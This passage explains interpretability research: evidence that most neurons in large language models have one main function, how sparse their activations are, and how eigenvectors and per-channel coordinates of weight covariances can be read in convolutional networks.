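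In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so the audit treats positive and negative activations separately. A weight covariance erases that distinction. Cammarata found similar results in larger models, including Kimi K3. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata estimated that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

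Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation the researcher considers. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that a description of what a neuron usually does is necessarily complete, since the neuron may do something else in combination with others.

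Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored, rely less on judgments of meaning. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many expert blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's written description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

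The sparsity result is the most relevant to rotations, because a rotation generally destroys sparsity. If a random rotation made a layer's activations look like draws from a bell curve, the strongest 7.8% would contain only about 38% of the total squared activation, and discarding the rest would remove most of the signal. A network that can do without 92.2% of its activations therefore probably uses axes that are far from random.

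The number of neurons needed can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within Gemma 3, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore be sparser but take more work to explain, even if every neuron has a short description.

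In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact that the model recalled usually meant changing many neurons, though these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

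This approach uses a neuron's outgoing weights, whereas the covariances discussed so far summarise incoming weights. Two channels with nearly perpendicular filters could have the same effect on the next layer, and $W^{\top}W$ for their own layer would not show it.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reached a similar conclusion about tracing computations. The January 2026 paper used ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct to repeat a case study that other researchers had done with specially trained replacement features, and got analogous results. It also notes that neurons tend to be less interpretable than sparse dictionary features, so their advantage is that they don't require training a second model.

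### Whether the eigenvectors are readable

Even if the covariance does not identify the channels, its eigenvectors might still be meaningful. Guth and Ménard did not characterise channel eigenvectors individually. High cosines between networks show that a direction is reproducible, but not what it detects.

Projecting a layer's responses onto a left singular vector measures how much of the matching right singular vector is in the input patch. Praggastis and colleagues therefore propose adjusting an image until this projection is large, as is commonly done for the response of a single channel. They do this for a set of examples, and the resulting images are meant to show which visual concepts correlate with each direction.

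They argue for singular vectors because training acts on the whole linear map. A feature that matters for the classification has to survive many layers, so the network must scale it up, and the singular values show which directions it scales. They also cite a result of Dittmer, King and Maass that only activations aligned with the largest singular values persist past the ReLU. If a channel's response is the sum of a strong component and a weak one, the strong one usually determines the sign, and therefore whether the ReLU passes the sum or sets it to zero. Size alone can't explain the result, because a ReLU without a bias leaves all positive numbers unchanged, however small.

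Praggastis and colleagues chose not to score their images against a list of predefined concepts. They argue that such a list assumes we already know everything meaningful in the images, and that a network might use legitimate distinctions nobody has named. They want to find what is important to the network's computation first and interpret it afterward. This is a good argument, but without a score it is difficult to compare their singular vectors with individual channels, whereas Network Dissection can count how many channels match a concept.

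Coherent-looking images are also weak evidence on their own, because images optimised for random directions may look coherent too. A fair comparison would use leading eigenvectors, single channels and random directions from the same layer. People would see the images that excite each direction most and predict its response to new images, without knowing which kind of direction it was. Random directions drawn from the span of the leading eigenvectors would be an especially useful control. If people predicted the responses of these directions as well as those of the eigenvectors, the subspace would be meaningful but not the particular axes within it.

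The results will probably be mixed. The example of cat and dog faces suggests that many eigenvectors will be contrasts, with one concept at each end. A researcher could interpret such an eigenvector by examining both ends. But when eigenvalues are close, the directions of their eigenvectors within the subspace they span depend on chance, so a label for one of them would not carry over to the next training run.

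### The coordinates of one channel

The eigenvectors become more informative about a single channel when one puts back the filters that the covariance averages over. Any filter is the sum of its components along the eigenvectors of the joint covariance,

$$w_o = \sum_r (w_o\cdot v_r)\,v_r, \qquad w_o\cdot v_r = s_r\,U_{o,r}.$$

A filter's coordinates along the eigenvectors come from the left singular vectors, which the covariance does not retain. For the two filters 60 degrees apart, the coordinates are (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Each filter has 75% of its squared length along the first eigenvector and 25% along the second. Because both filters have the same shares, only the sign of the second coordinate distinguishes a cat detector from a dog detector.

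We can use a channel's coordinates to estimate how much training has shaped it. In the scattering network that needed only about 30 of 128 directions, a random filter would have on average 23% of its squared length in those 30. A channel with 90% there has clearly changed during training, while one with 25% may still be close to its random starting weights.

Dividing each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue makes the average square over channels equal to 1. If the Gaussian rainbow model holds, these scaled coordinates behave like draws from a standard normal distribution. A layer of 512 channels with 30 learned directions has 15,360 scaled coordinates, and the largest should have an absolute value of about 4. A coordinate of 10 would be very unlikely under the model, so its channel would be a good candidate for a specialised detector.

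The check works only for some of the directions at a time. If a layer has no more filters than input dimensions and the filters are linearly independent, scaling all the coordinates by the layer's own covariance makes every filter exactly the same length, so even an unusual channel cannot stand out overall. Using only the leading directions avoids this, as does taking the covariance from other networks after alignment.

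Even a complete set of coordinates describes only a channel's filter, and the channel's behaviour also depends on its bias. For example, a channel with the filter (1, 1) and inputs that are either 0 or 1 responds when at least one input is 1 if its bias is −0.5, but only when both are 1 if its bias is −1.5. The coordinates are the same in both cases, but a person would describe the first channel as "either" and the second as "both". In networks without explicit biases, the learned offset in batch normalisation can have the same effect.

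The coordinates also do not show how often the channel responds, which depends on the images, or how later layers use the response. The next layer's channel covariance gives some information about that use. Its $i$th diagonal entry is the average squared weight on channel $i$, which shows how strongly that layer uses the channel overall, but not whether one filter depends heavily on it or hundreds use it slightly.

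In deeper layers, interpreting the coordinates visually requires images, just as interpreting the channel itself does. In practice, one could use the scaled coordinates to find channels that a Gaussian cannot explain, then examine those channels with images. In an ImageNet network, one could also test whether the channels with extreme coordinates are the ones that people find recognisable. If they are, departures from the Gaussian model would help to locate specialised channels. If recognisable channels have ordinary coordinates, whatever makes them recognisable would have to lie in combinations of directions, in their thresholds, or in how later layers use them.
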